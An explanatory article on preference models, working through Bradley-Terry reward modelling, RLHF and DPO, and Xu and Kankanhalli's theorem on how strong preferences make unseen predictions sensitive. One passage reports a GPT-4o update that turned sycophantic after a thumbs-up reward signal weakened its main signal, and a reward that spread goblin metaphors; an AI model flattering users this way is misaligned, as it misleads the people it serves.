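# How Small Changes in Training Preferences Alter What Preference Models Predict, and What This Means for Value Alignment

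## What preference models are and what it means for one to be sensitive

A preference model is a statistical model that gives the probability that people will prefer one option to another. The best-known form, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, has been used to rank competitors such as sports teams from their match results. Developers of large language models now use the same mathematics for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one, so developers fit a model to many such choices and use it in place of a formula.

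A preference model is sensitive if a small change in what it learned in training produces a large change in what it predicts elsewhere. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that the standard models can be sensitive in this way when some preferences are strong, meaning that their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. How much this matters for real language models is a separate question, and much of the evidence on it comes from other researchers, who used different methods and often studied a slightly different problem.

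### From comparisons to scores

Preference models are trained on comparisons. An annotator, or in many recent datasets a strong language model, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a preference model that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. They usually build the reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

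Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that $A$ beats $B$ to

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

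Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, and a reward model scores response $A$ at 2.0 and response $B$ at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that $A$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. This probability corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5, the score difference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, always equal the difference between the two scores. Near 0 and 1, small changes in probability correspond to large changes in log-odds. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 takes a score change of only 0.41, while moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 2.3, although the probability rises by less than a hundredth.

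*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) offers one interpretation of a probability like 0.82. It assumes that every response has a single true utility, that each annotator perceives this utility with a personal bias, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems better. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick $A$ is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. Under this interpretation, 0.82 measures disagreement among annotators, each of whom may be quite certain.

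Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For one comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. In the kettle example an annotator who picks $A$ contributes a loss of 0.20, and one who picks $B$ contributes 1.70. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

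The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, without ever reaching a minimum. If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 82 choose $A$, the loss over all their labels is lowest when the gap is about 1.5. Usually, though, one annotator judges each pair once, and that single label doesn't limit the gap. The size of the gap then depends on everything else the network has to fit and on how long training runs. Lambert reports that developers most commonly make a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

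### Why only differences count

If the reward model had scored the two kettle answers at 102.0 and 100.5, the predicted probability would still be 0.82. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write the shifted model as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C$ can take a different value for each prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot distinguish $r$ from $r'$. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and such data give no basis for comparing it with the score of a response to another prompt.

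Two reward models can give very different raw scores and still make identical predictions. This is harmless when a model is used alone, but it matters when someone combines several models or asks whether they agree. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Any fair test of disagreement has to use each model's score differences between responses, or the rankings and probabilities that follow from them.

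### How the scores shape a language model

Researchers call the language model that a reward model trains or steers the policy. The classic way to train it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert sets out in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. In the last step the policy generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores these, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without some restraint this last step would pull the policy towards any text that happens to score well, sensible or not, so the objective includes a penalty:

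$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. After a language model's initial training, developers now use other methods alongside RLHF, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers like mathematics. RLHF and related methods remain the main tools where quality is a matter of preference.

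Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from a fact about the objective above, namely that the best possible policy for a reward $r$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the $Z$ term cancels, for the same reason that $C(x)$ did. What remains is a Bradley-Terry loss in which the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, play the part of scores. Developers can then train the policy on the comparisons directly. Lambert remarks that people often miss that DPO is still learning a reward model, only an implicit one. A weakness of the Bradley-Terry model is thus a possible weakness of DPO too.

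Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ responses from the policy for each prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. This takes more computation per answer, but it is convenient for experiments because it is simple and exposes the reward model's rankings without further training.

Flaws in a reward do reach the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The company began to withdraw it three days after release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal used to train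 ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company reports that it removed the signal and filtered the training data. Both episodes show a policy picking up the bias of its reward. Neither shows whether a slight change in preference data would have produced a different reward model, which is harder to establish.

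### Why most preferences are unseen

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In the data they cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate one score for each chatbot. In reward modelling, the items being scored are individual responses, and each typically appears in a single comparison. A dataset with $N$ responses therefore has only $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores reliably takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$.

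A separate score for each response would be of little use anyway, because the responses that matter in deployment do not exist yet when the annotators do their work. Reward models instead score features of the text. The network turns each response into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and learns a function from embeddings to scores. A new response's score therefore depends on what it has in common with earlier responses. Sports analysts similarly rate a new team by its line-up or funding.

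An unseen preference is a preference between two options that the training data never compare directly. For example, annotators might compare kettle answer $A$ with $B$, and $B$ with a third answer $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. If the reward model scores $C$ at −1.0, it predicts that $A$ beats $C$ with log-odds of 3.0, or a probability of 0.95. Most of the preferences a reward model predicts in use are unseen, usually between responses that appear nowhere in the data. Best-of-16 selection on a new prompt, for instance, ranks 16 new responses, which form 120 pairs that no annotator has judged. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that RLHF adds a further difficulty, because training shifts the policy's responses away from those the reward model was trained on.

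More data of the same sort would not necessarily help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry form, a model that minimises the loss recovers the exact probabilities for the pairs compared in the data. Accuracy on other pairs is not guaranteed and depends on how well the model's features connect them to the compared pairs.

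### Three questions about stability

Researchers use "stability" in at least three senses when they discuss reward models, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The retraining question is whether two reward models trained on the same comparisons, but with different random seeds or settings, agree on unseen pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons could diverge on new outputs, a problem called underspecification. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a smaller test of the same kind, in which ten scoring layers on a shared Gemma-2B language model varied substantially in the score difference between accepted and rejected responses. A constant added to all of a model's scores cancels out of that difference, so the ten did not differ only by harmless constants.

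The data question is how far a model moves when its training dataset changes slightly. Xu and Kankanhalli treat this as a distinct consequence of their theorem, although they illustrate both consequences with the same numbers. They also tested it by training a language model with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds while varying the proportions. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public preference datasets and compared their accuracy on the same test. Their results are also relevant, but the four datasets differ greatly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a small change.

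Tests of sensitivity to rewording keep the reward model fixed and change only its input. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and responses in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. Swapping the answer formats in mathematics problems could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests 26 reward models on perturbed inputs and suggests that some rely more on surface wording than on meaning. Wu and colleagues distinguish this fault from the opposite one, failing to react when the meaning changes. A model that gave every response the same score would pass any rewording test but could not rank responses.

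A model can have one of these properties without the others. Ten reward models trained on the same data might agree on every unseen pair and still all give a lower score to a correct answer because of its formatting. The theorem on strong preferences is relevant to the questions about retraining and data, because a new random seed or an edited dataset can slightly change a learned probability, and the theorem concerns how such a change affects other pairs. The theorem does not cover rewording, which replaces an old option with a new one.

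### The worry for alignment

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. Two reward models could do equally well on this check and still rank unseen responses differently, so what the policy learns about responses that no annotator judged would depend on which model its developers used. The concern is greater for strong preferences, because they are often the ones developers most want to instil, such as the preference for refusing a dangerous request over complying with it. If predictions about other pairs depend on whether the model learned such a preference at a probability of 0.98 or 0.9999, a difference too small for anyone to notice in training could determine how an AI system weighs values in a situation that nobody tested. Xu and Kankanhalli caution that a language model is trained with a preference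 model but is not one itself, so it may not show exactly the sensitivities that the mathematics predicts.

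## How one preference probability determines another

In a model built on scores, the probabilities for different pairs depend on one another. In best-of-16 selection, 15 numbers determine the probabilities of all 120 pairs, because only the differences between the 16 scores matter. In general, $n$ options form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Three options form three pairs and leave two free parameters, so any two of the probabilities determine the third. Xu and Kankanhalli's theorem covers this smallest case.

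### Two known probabilities give the third

For three options $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $p_{ij}$. Annotators have compared $i$ with $k$ and $k$ with $j$, but never $i$ with $j$, so $p_{ij}$ is an unseen preference. Xu and Kankanhalli begin with a general model in which $p_{ij} = g(s_i - s_j)$, where the curve $g$ turns the difference between the scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ into a probability.

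The analysis rests on five assumptions. First, the probability $p_{ij}$ that option $i$ is preferred to option $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores, through a function $g$. Second, $g$ is strictly increasing, so a larger lead always means a higher probability. Third, $g$ approaches 0 for very negative differences and 1 for very positive ones. Fourth, $g(x) + g(-x) = 1$, so $p_{ij}$ and $p_{ji}$ add up to one. Fifth, $g$ has a continuous derivative. The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model meets all five conditions, as does the cumulative normal curve of the older Thurstone-Mosteller model.

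Because $g$ rises strictly, it has an inverse $g^{-1}$, which converts a probability back into a score difference. The lead of $i$ over $j$ is the lead of $i$ over $k$ plus the lead of $k$ over $j$, and therefore

$$p_{ij} = g\big(g^{-1}(p_{ik}) + g^{-1}(p_{kj})\big)$$

This is the paper's first lemma. It holds exactly for any reward model that uses such a curve to turn scores into probabilities, regardless of the size of the network that computes the scores. Applying it requires no information about how training went.

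### Why the rate of change has no upper limit

The next step is to ask how fast $p_{ij}$ moves when $p_{ik}$ moves a little and $p_{kj}$ stays where it is. Xu and Kankanhalli call $p_{ij}$ $M$-sensitive to $p_{ik}$ at a given point if the rate of change there is greater than $M$ in absolute value. They are mainly interested in $M$ above 1, where the unseen probability changes faster than the probability it depends on. Applying the chain rule to the lemma gives

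$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{g'(s_i - s_j)}{g'(s_i - s_k)}$$

where $g'$ is the slope of the curve. The rate is thus a ratio of two slopes, taken at two places on the same curve. If $i$ beats $k$ almost always, $s_i - s_k$ lies far out where the curve is nearly flat, and the denominator is tiny. A small step in $p_{ik}$ then stands for a large step in the score of $i$. If $i$ and $j$ are about equally good, $s_i - s_j$ lies in the steep middle, where a large step in score moves the probability a long way.

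The theorem extends this to every $M$, however large. Let $\delta$ be a score difference at which the slope is positive. Beyond some point $x_0$, the slope stays below $g'(\delta)/M$. If $p_{ik}$ is greater than $g(x_0)$, and $p_{kj}$ is chosen so that $i$'s score exceeds $j$'s by exactly $\delta$, then the numerator is $g'(\delta)$ and the denominator is smaller than $g'(\delta)/M$, so the ratio exceeds $M$. The same argument works for probabilities near 0, which Xu and Kankanhalli include in the version of the theorem on their conference poster.

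The proof relies on a second lemma, that the slope of $g$ shrinks to zero at both ends, but this lemma does not follow from the five assumptions. The paper's argument for it is by contradiction. If the slope kept returning to some fixed height, the curve would keep climbing by a fixed amount and eventually pass 1. That holds only if the steep stretches have some minimum width, which continuity alone doesn't guarantee. One counterexample has a slope equal to half the slope of the logistic curve plus a triangular spike of height ½ and base width $1/2^n$ at each positive whole number $n$, with the spikes mirrored on the negative side. The spikes have a total area of ½ and the halved logistic slope supplies the other ½, so the curve still climbs from 0 to 1 and meets all five assumptions. Yet its slope is at least ½ at every whole number other than zero. With this curve, if $s_i - s_k$ is a whole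 number other than zero, the rate never exceeds 1.2, no matter how close $p_{ik}$ is to 1.

The missing condition, familiar from control theory, is that the slope $g'$ be uniformly continuous, meaning that a single limit on how much it can change over a short distance applies everywhere. *Variations on Barbălat's Lemma* (Farkas and Wegner, 2014) gives a direct proof that a uniformly continuous function tends to zero if its integral up to infinity exists. The integral of $g'$ is $g$, which levels off at 1, so a uniformly continuous slope must tend to zero. A bounded derivative guarantees uniform continuity, as Sun (2023) notes in *A gathering of Barbalat's lemmas and their (unsung) cousins*. The slope of the logistic curve never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of score, and that of the standard normal curve by no more than 0.25, so both common models meet the condition. The claim that every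 $p_{ik}$ above some threshold is sensitive fails for the spiked curve, although the rate still becomes as large as one likes in the nearly flat stretches between its spikes.

A smaller gap concerns the order in which the probabilities are chosen. Xu and Kankanhalli state the theorem with one value of $p_{kj}$ for every $p_{ik}$ above the threshold, but their proof picks a new $p_{kj}$ for each $p_{ik}$. A single value is enough for the logistic and normal curves, but not for a curve whose tails flatten more slowly, such as the cumulative Cauchy curve, because for any fixed $p_{kj}$ the rate falls back towards 1 as $p_{ik}$ approaches 1. Neither gap affects the Bradley-Terry model, which can be worked out exactly.

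### When the Bradley-Terry model is sensitive

Under the Bradley-Terry model the lemma takes a simple form, in which the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} \times \frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}$$

If $i$ beats $k$ at 3 to 1 and $k$ beats $j$ at 2 to 1, then $i$ beats $j$ at 6 to 1. Choice theorists have long known this relation in the form of Luce's Product Rule, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, cite as the basis of the classical characterisation of the model for choices between two options. The rule requires that $p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}$ equal $p_{ki}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ij}$, so the product is the same in either direction around the three options. Rearranging this equation shows that the odds of $i$ over $j$ equal the odds of $i$ over $k$ times the odds of $k$ over $j$.

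Xu and Kankanhalli derive the rate of change in closed form, which can also be written in a way that is easier to read:

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{(p_{ik}+p_{kj}-2p_{ik}p_{kj}-1)^2} = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The rate is therefore high when the unseen preference is close to even and the known preference is close to certain. The second form also shows that, for a given $p_{ik}$, the rate is at most $1/\big(4p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\big)$. This limit is about 2.8 when $p_{ik}$ is 0.9, 25 when it is 0.99, and 250 when it is 0.999. The theorem's claim that the rate has no upper limit holds only because $p_{ik}$ can be arbitrarily close to 1.

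Solving for the points where the rate exceeds $M$ gives the sensitive region. For $M$ above 1 it has two parts:

$$0 < p_{kj} < \frac{1}{1+M} \;\text{ and }\; \gamma < p_{ik} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{M}{1+M} < p_{kj} < 1 \;\text{ and }\; 0 < p_{ik} < \gamma$$

$$\text{with}\quad \gamma = \frac{1 - p_{kj} - \sqrt{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})/M}}{1 - 2p_{kj}}$$

Sensitivity arises when annotators have compared each of two options, $i$ and $j$, only with a third option, $k$, that is far worse or far better than both. This means that $k$ either loses to both nearly always or beats both nearly always.

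Suppose annotators compare each of two good answers about descaling a kettle with a third that recommends sandpaper, but never with each other. Nearly everyone rejects the sandpaper, so the reward model learns to score both good answers far above it. The model's prediction about which good answer is better depends on the difference between these two wide margins, and a modest error in either margin can be larger than that difference.

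Strong preferences alone do not make a prediction sensitive to small changes. If $i$ beats $k$ with probability 0.99 and $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.98, the odds for $i$ over $j$ are 99 times 49, or 4,851 to 1. The prediction's rate of change with respect to $p_{ik}$ is only about 0.02, so moving $p_{ik}$ by a percentage point or so barely affects it. Fang and colleagues call the underlying property strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if the model favours $i$ over $k$ and $k$ over $j$, its preference for $i$ over $j$ is at least as strong as either of the other two. In this example, the prediction is already so close to certainty that it has little room to move.

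### Two models that almost agree

The paper's main example uses a dataset in which $i$ beats $k$ in 99% of comparisons and $k$ beats $j$ in 2%. Xu and Kankanhalli suppose that two reward models train on these data and, through random variation or different settings, learn slightly different values for the first preference. Model A's value is 1% too high, at 0.9999, and Model B's is 1% too low, at 0.9801. Both learn the second preference exactly.

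The odds of $k$ over $j$ are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49, so dividing the odds of $i$ over $k$ by 49 gives the implied odds of $i$ over $j$. In the data, the odds of $i$ over $k$ are 99 to 1, which implies odds of about 2 to 1 for $i$ over $j$. Model A's odds of 9,999 to 1 for $i$ over $k$ imply about 204 to 1, and Model B's odds of about 49.25 to 1 imply almost exactly even odds.

| | $p_{ik}$ | $p_{kj}$ | Odds of $i$ over $j$ | $p_{ij}$ | Rate of change |
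|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.99 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.67 | 22 |
| Model A | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 204 | 0.995 | 49 |
| Model B | 0.9801 | 0.02 | 1.005 | 0.50 | 13 |

Model A predicts a near-certain preference for $i$ over $j$, while Model B predicts no preference. The data support neither prediction, since they imply a moderate preference of 0.67. A difference of two percentage points between the models on a pair that annotators compared leads to a difference of 49 points on $i$ and $j$, which they did not compare.

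The paper gives Model A's prediction in this example as 0.96, then as 0.95 for the same inputs a few pages later. The paper's formula gives 0.995, so both figures are wrong. Xu and Kankanhalli's poster has the correct values, 0.9951 and 0.5013. The errors make the effect look slightly smaller than it is.

The effect doesn't depend on the logistic curve. With the normal curve instead, the same inputs give 0.61 for the data, 0.95 for Model A and 0.50 for Model B. These predictions are a little closer together because the normal curve approaches certainty faster, so a probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a less extreme score.

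How much the example shows depends on two of its assumptions. One is that a 1% error is small. This is open to dispute, because raising 0.99 by 1% closes 99% of the gap between 0.99 and 1.

The other assumption is that $p_{kj}$ stays fixed while $p_{ik}$ changes, which happens when the score of $i$ moves and the scores of $j$ and $k$ do not. Suppose instead that retraining raises the score of $k$, which both pairs share, by just enough to halve the odds of $i$ over $k$. Then $p_{ik}$ falls from 0.99 to 0.98, almost as it does in Model B. But the odds of $k$ over $j$ double, raising $p_{kj}$ from 0.02 to 0.04. The product of the two odds is unchanged, so the unseen preference stays at 0.67. The same change in $p_{ik}$ can therefore shift the unseen preference a great deal or not at all, depending on which score moved, and checking $p_{ik}$ alone does not reveal which one did.

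### How large the sensitive region is

All possible pairs of values for $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ form a square with sides of length 1. Xu and Kankanhalli measure the extent of the sensitivity by the area of the sensitive region within this square, which for $M$ above 1 is

$$\text{Area}(M) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}\ln\frac{\sqrt{M}+1}{\sqrt{M}-1}$$

The area of the region is twice the integral of the width of one part, since the two parts are mirror images. The table gives some values and the limits a point must satisfy to lie in the part where $k$ is far worse than the other two.

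| Rate above | $p_{ik}$ must exceed | $p_{kj}$ must be below | Share of the square (both parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.333 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.167 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.974 | 0.091 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.987 | 0.048 | 0.08% |

For large $M$ the area is close to $1/(3M^2)$, so doubling $M$ divides it by about four. In about 35% of the square, the unseen probability changes faster than $p_{ik}$. Xu and Kankanhalli describe the regions as not negligible even for fairly large $M$. Their example, with a rate of 22 at the values in the data, lies in a region that covers less than a thousandth of the square.

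These shares, whether large or small, would equal the frequency of sensitivity in practice only if $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ were independent and every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely. Real reward models' predictions are not distributed that way, as Xu and Kankanhalli point out in an appendix. If scores follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the Bradley-Terry probabilities cluster around 0.5 when $\sigma^2$ is at most 1. When $\sigma^2$ is greater than 1, they form two peaks, which move towards 0 and 1 as the variance grows. A reward model with widely spread scores therefore makes many of its predictions near the edges of the square, where the sensitive regions lie.

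The probabilities $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ are not independent, because both depend on the score of $k$. If $k$ has a very low score, $p_{ik}$ tends to be high and $p_{kj}$ tends to be low, the combination that produces sensitivity. If the three responses have independent scores from the same distribution, $k$ is the best or the worst of them with probability 2/3.

Together these effects can be large. If three scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the rate exceeds 10 in roughly 0.3% of cases, close to what the area would suggest. With a standard deviation of 3, it exceeds 10 in roughly 18% of cases. With a standard deviation of 0.5, as there might be for very similar responses, it almost never does. These figures assume that annotators compare responses at random. In a real system, the frequency depends on the spread of the scores and on which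 responses the developers pair up, and the area formula accounts for neither.

Because $p_{ij}$ must stay between 0 and 1, the rate can exceed 20 over at most a twentieth of the range of $p_{ik}$. Multiplying the rate at one point by the size of a change gives a fair estimate only for very small changes. In the example, multiplying the rate of 22 at the data's values by Model A's extra 0.0099 gives an estimated rise in the unseen preference from 0.67 to 0.89, but the actual value is 0.995. For larger changes, it is safer to recalculate the preference by multiplying the odds.

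### The consequences and their limits

Xu and Kankanhalli draw two practical consequences. The first is that reward models that behave similarly on the training set may assign very different probabilities to unseen preferences, as Models A and B do. Small errors in fitting the same data cause this difference. A developer who compared the two models on the pairs in the data would find that their probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and that they always pick the same winner.

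A minor change in the data may also lead to a significantly different model. The paper imagines two datasets, one with probabilities 0.9999 and 0.02 and the other with 0.9801 and 0.02, and two models that each fit their own dataset perfectly. The arithmetic is the same as before. In the earlier case, more careful training could bring Models A and B closer to the data and so to each other. It would not help here, because both models already match their data exactly and the datasets themselves imply different answers about $i$ and $j$. Only a direct comparison of $i$ with $j$, or a less lopsided comparison for each of them, would settle which answer is right.

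Both consequences depend on how much learned probabilities change in real training. The theorem gives only the effect of a small change in one learned probability on another. The 1% in the example is an assumption, not based on measurements of reward models. If repeated training runs reproduced strong preferences to within 0.01 percentage points, a rate of 22 would shift the unseen preference by only about 0.2 percentage points.

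Xu and Kankanhalli also acknowledge that their analysis covers a finite set of options, whereas the possible responses to a prompt are practically endless. They consider this a minor concern in practice, and the lemma supports this view because it involves only three options at a time.

A more serious limit is that human preferences may be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. Fang and colleagues explain that no set of scores can reproduce such a pattern, and Xu and Kankanhalli accept that their results do not apply to it. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on cyclic choices would still satisfy the lemma, because it calculates every probability from scores. If the cycle were perfectly balanced, the model would fit best by giving all three options the same score and predicting 0.5 for every pair. These predictions would be consistent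 with one another but would not match people's actual preferences. When preferences are cyclic, a wrong prediction about an unseen pair may therefore come from the model's form, and fitting the known probabilities more exactly would not fix it.

Finally, a policy is not itself a preference model, so the preferences it states in words need not follow the lemma. When Xu and Kankanhalli trained language models on strong preferences, the models' stated choices shifted abruptly, but not always in the sensitive region given by the formula.

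## When a change counts as small

Xu and Kankanhalli measure change as a difference in probability. In their example, Models A and B differ by two percentage points on a pair that annotators compared and by 49 points on a pair they never compared. In log-odds, the two differences are equal, which is the main objection to reading the theorem as a warning.

### The log-odds objection

Taking logarithms turns the product of odds into a sum:

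$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} + \log\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}$$

Adding one unit to the first term on the right adds one unit to the total, however strong the preferences are, so the change is not amplified. A critic could say that the theorem only describes the shape of the logistic curve.

On this view the two models were never close to agreeing. Model B's probability of 0.9801 for $i$ over $k$ corresponds to log-odds of 3.9, and Model A's 0.9999 to log-odds of 9.2. The difference of 5.3 is as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.995, and their predictions for $i$ and $j$ are the same distance apart. Model B implies that one annotator in 50 would prefer $k$, and Model A that one in 10,000 would, so the odds of dissent differ about 200-fold. Describing both as 1% errors also hides that Model B halves the true odds while Model A multiplies them by 101.

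The objection is mathematically correct, but a difference can do harm without being amplified. RLHF trains the policy on scores. Under the usual KL-penalized objective, the best policy's odds of producing $i$ instead of $j$ equal the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_i-r_j)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, Model A's scores multiply those odds by 204, and Model B's leave them almost unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ widens the difference.

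Best-of-$n$ selection is less sensitive to small changes because it uses only the order of the scores. Both models rank $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ last, so they would return the same response. Sun and colleagues argue that, for this kind of optimisation, a reward model only needs to preserve the true order, and that accurate probabilities are a harder and often unnecessary goal.

### What accuracy and loss show

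The better reply to the objection is that developers don't usually monitor log-odds. They judge a reward model by its accuracy and average loss, and a change of 5.3 in one score gap can barely affect either.

Accuracy doesn't change. Both models favour $i$ over $k$ and $j$ over $k$, so if the two pairs are equally common, both match 98.5% of the annotators' choices, as would any model that ranks $k$ last.

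The loss does change. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preferences and the predicted ones, taken over the pairs in the data. The constant reflects disagreement among annotators, which no model can remove. The rest is the excess loss. For one pair with true probability $p$ and predicted probability $q$ it is

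$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table gives this excess for several learned values of $p_{ik}$ when the true value is 0.99, with $p_{kj}$ fixed at 0.02.

| Learned $p_{ik}$ | Excess loss per comparison of $i$ and $k$ | Implied $p_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 (Model A) | 0.036 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 (data) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9801 (Model B) | 0.003 | 0.50 |
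| 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.40 |

For comparison, a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. If comparisons like this one made up 1% of a dataset, Model A's error would raise the average loss by less than 0.0004. A model that learned 0.97 would reverse the order of $i$ and $j$ while raising the loss only a quarter as much as Model A does. The average excludes pairs that annotators never compared, such as $i$ and $j$.

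However, the loss penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and Model A's excess loss is about twelve times Model B's. In 1,000 comparisons of $i$ with $k$, Model A predicts 0.1 dissenting votes on average, but about ten would occur. A developer who had that many labels for this pair and examined the pair separately would reject Model A at once. The error goes unnoticed when the developer looks only at averages over a whole dataset, or when each pair has few labels.

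### What a finite dataset can settle

Even a perfectly fitted model is still affected by sampling error in its data. A comparison whose outcome is nearly certain provides little information about the size of the score gap. This information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one option is preferred to the other, so a comparison with $p = 0.99$ provides about 4% as much as one between evenly matched options.

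Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, describe how this information combines by treating the comparisons as an electrical network. Each option is a junction, and a pair with $m$ comparisons is a wire with conductance $m\,p(1-p)$. In large samples, the variance of an estimated score gap is the effective resistance between the two options. Here the only route from $i$ to $j$ runs through $k$, so the two resistances add, as they do for resistors in series. With 1,000 comparisons of each observed pair, the variance is

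$$\frac{1}{1000 \times 0.99 \times 0.01} + \frac{1}{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.101 + 0.051 = 0.152$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.39. The estimated log-odds of $i$ over $j$ are therefore 0.70 ± 0.76, and the 95% interval for the probability runs from about 0.48 to 0.81. This interval includes 0.5, so even after 2,000 judgements the data are consistent with people being indifferent between $i$ and $j$.

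With 1,000 direct comparisons of $i$ and $j$, the interval would run from 0.64 to 0.70. The 2,000 indirect judgements carry as much information about this pair as 30 direct ones, and matching the precision of the direct estimate would take about 34,000 comparisons of each observed pair. Most of the lost precision comes from the difference in quality between $k$ and $j$, rather than from the use of a third option. If $k$ had been exactly as good as $j$, 1,000 comparisons of each observed pair would have given an interval from 0.63 to 0.71.

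In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) studied the case where every compared pair has the same large number of comparisons. They found that the relative error in estimated quality scales with the square root of the comparison graph's resistance, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

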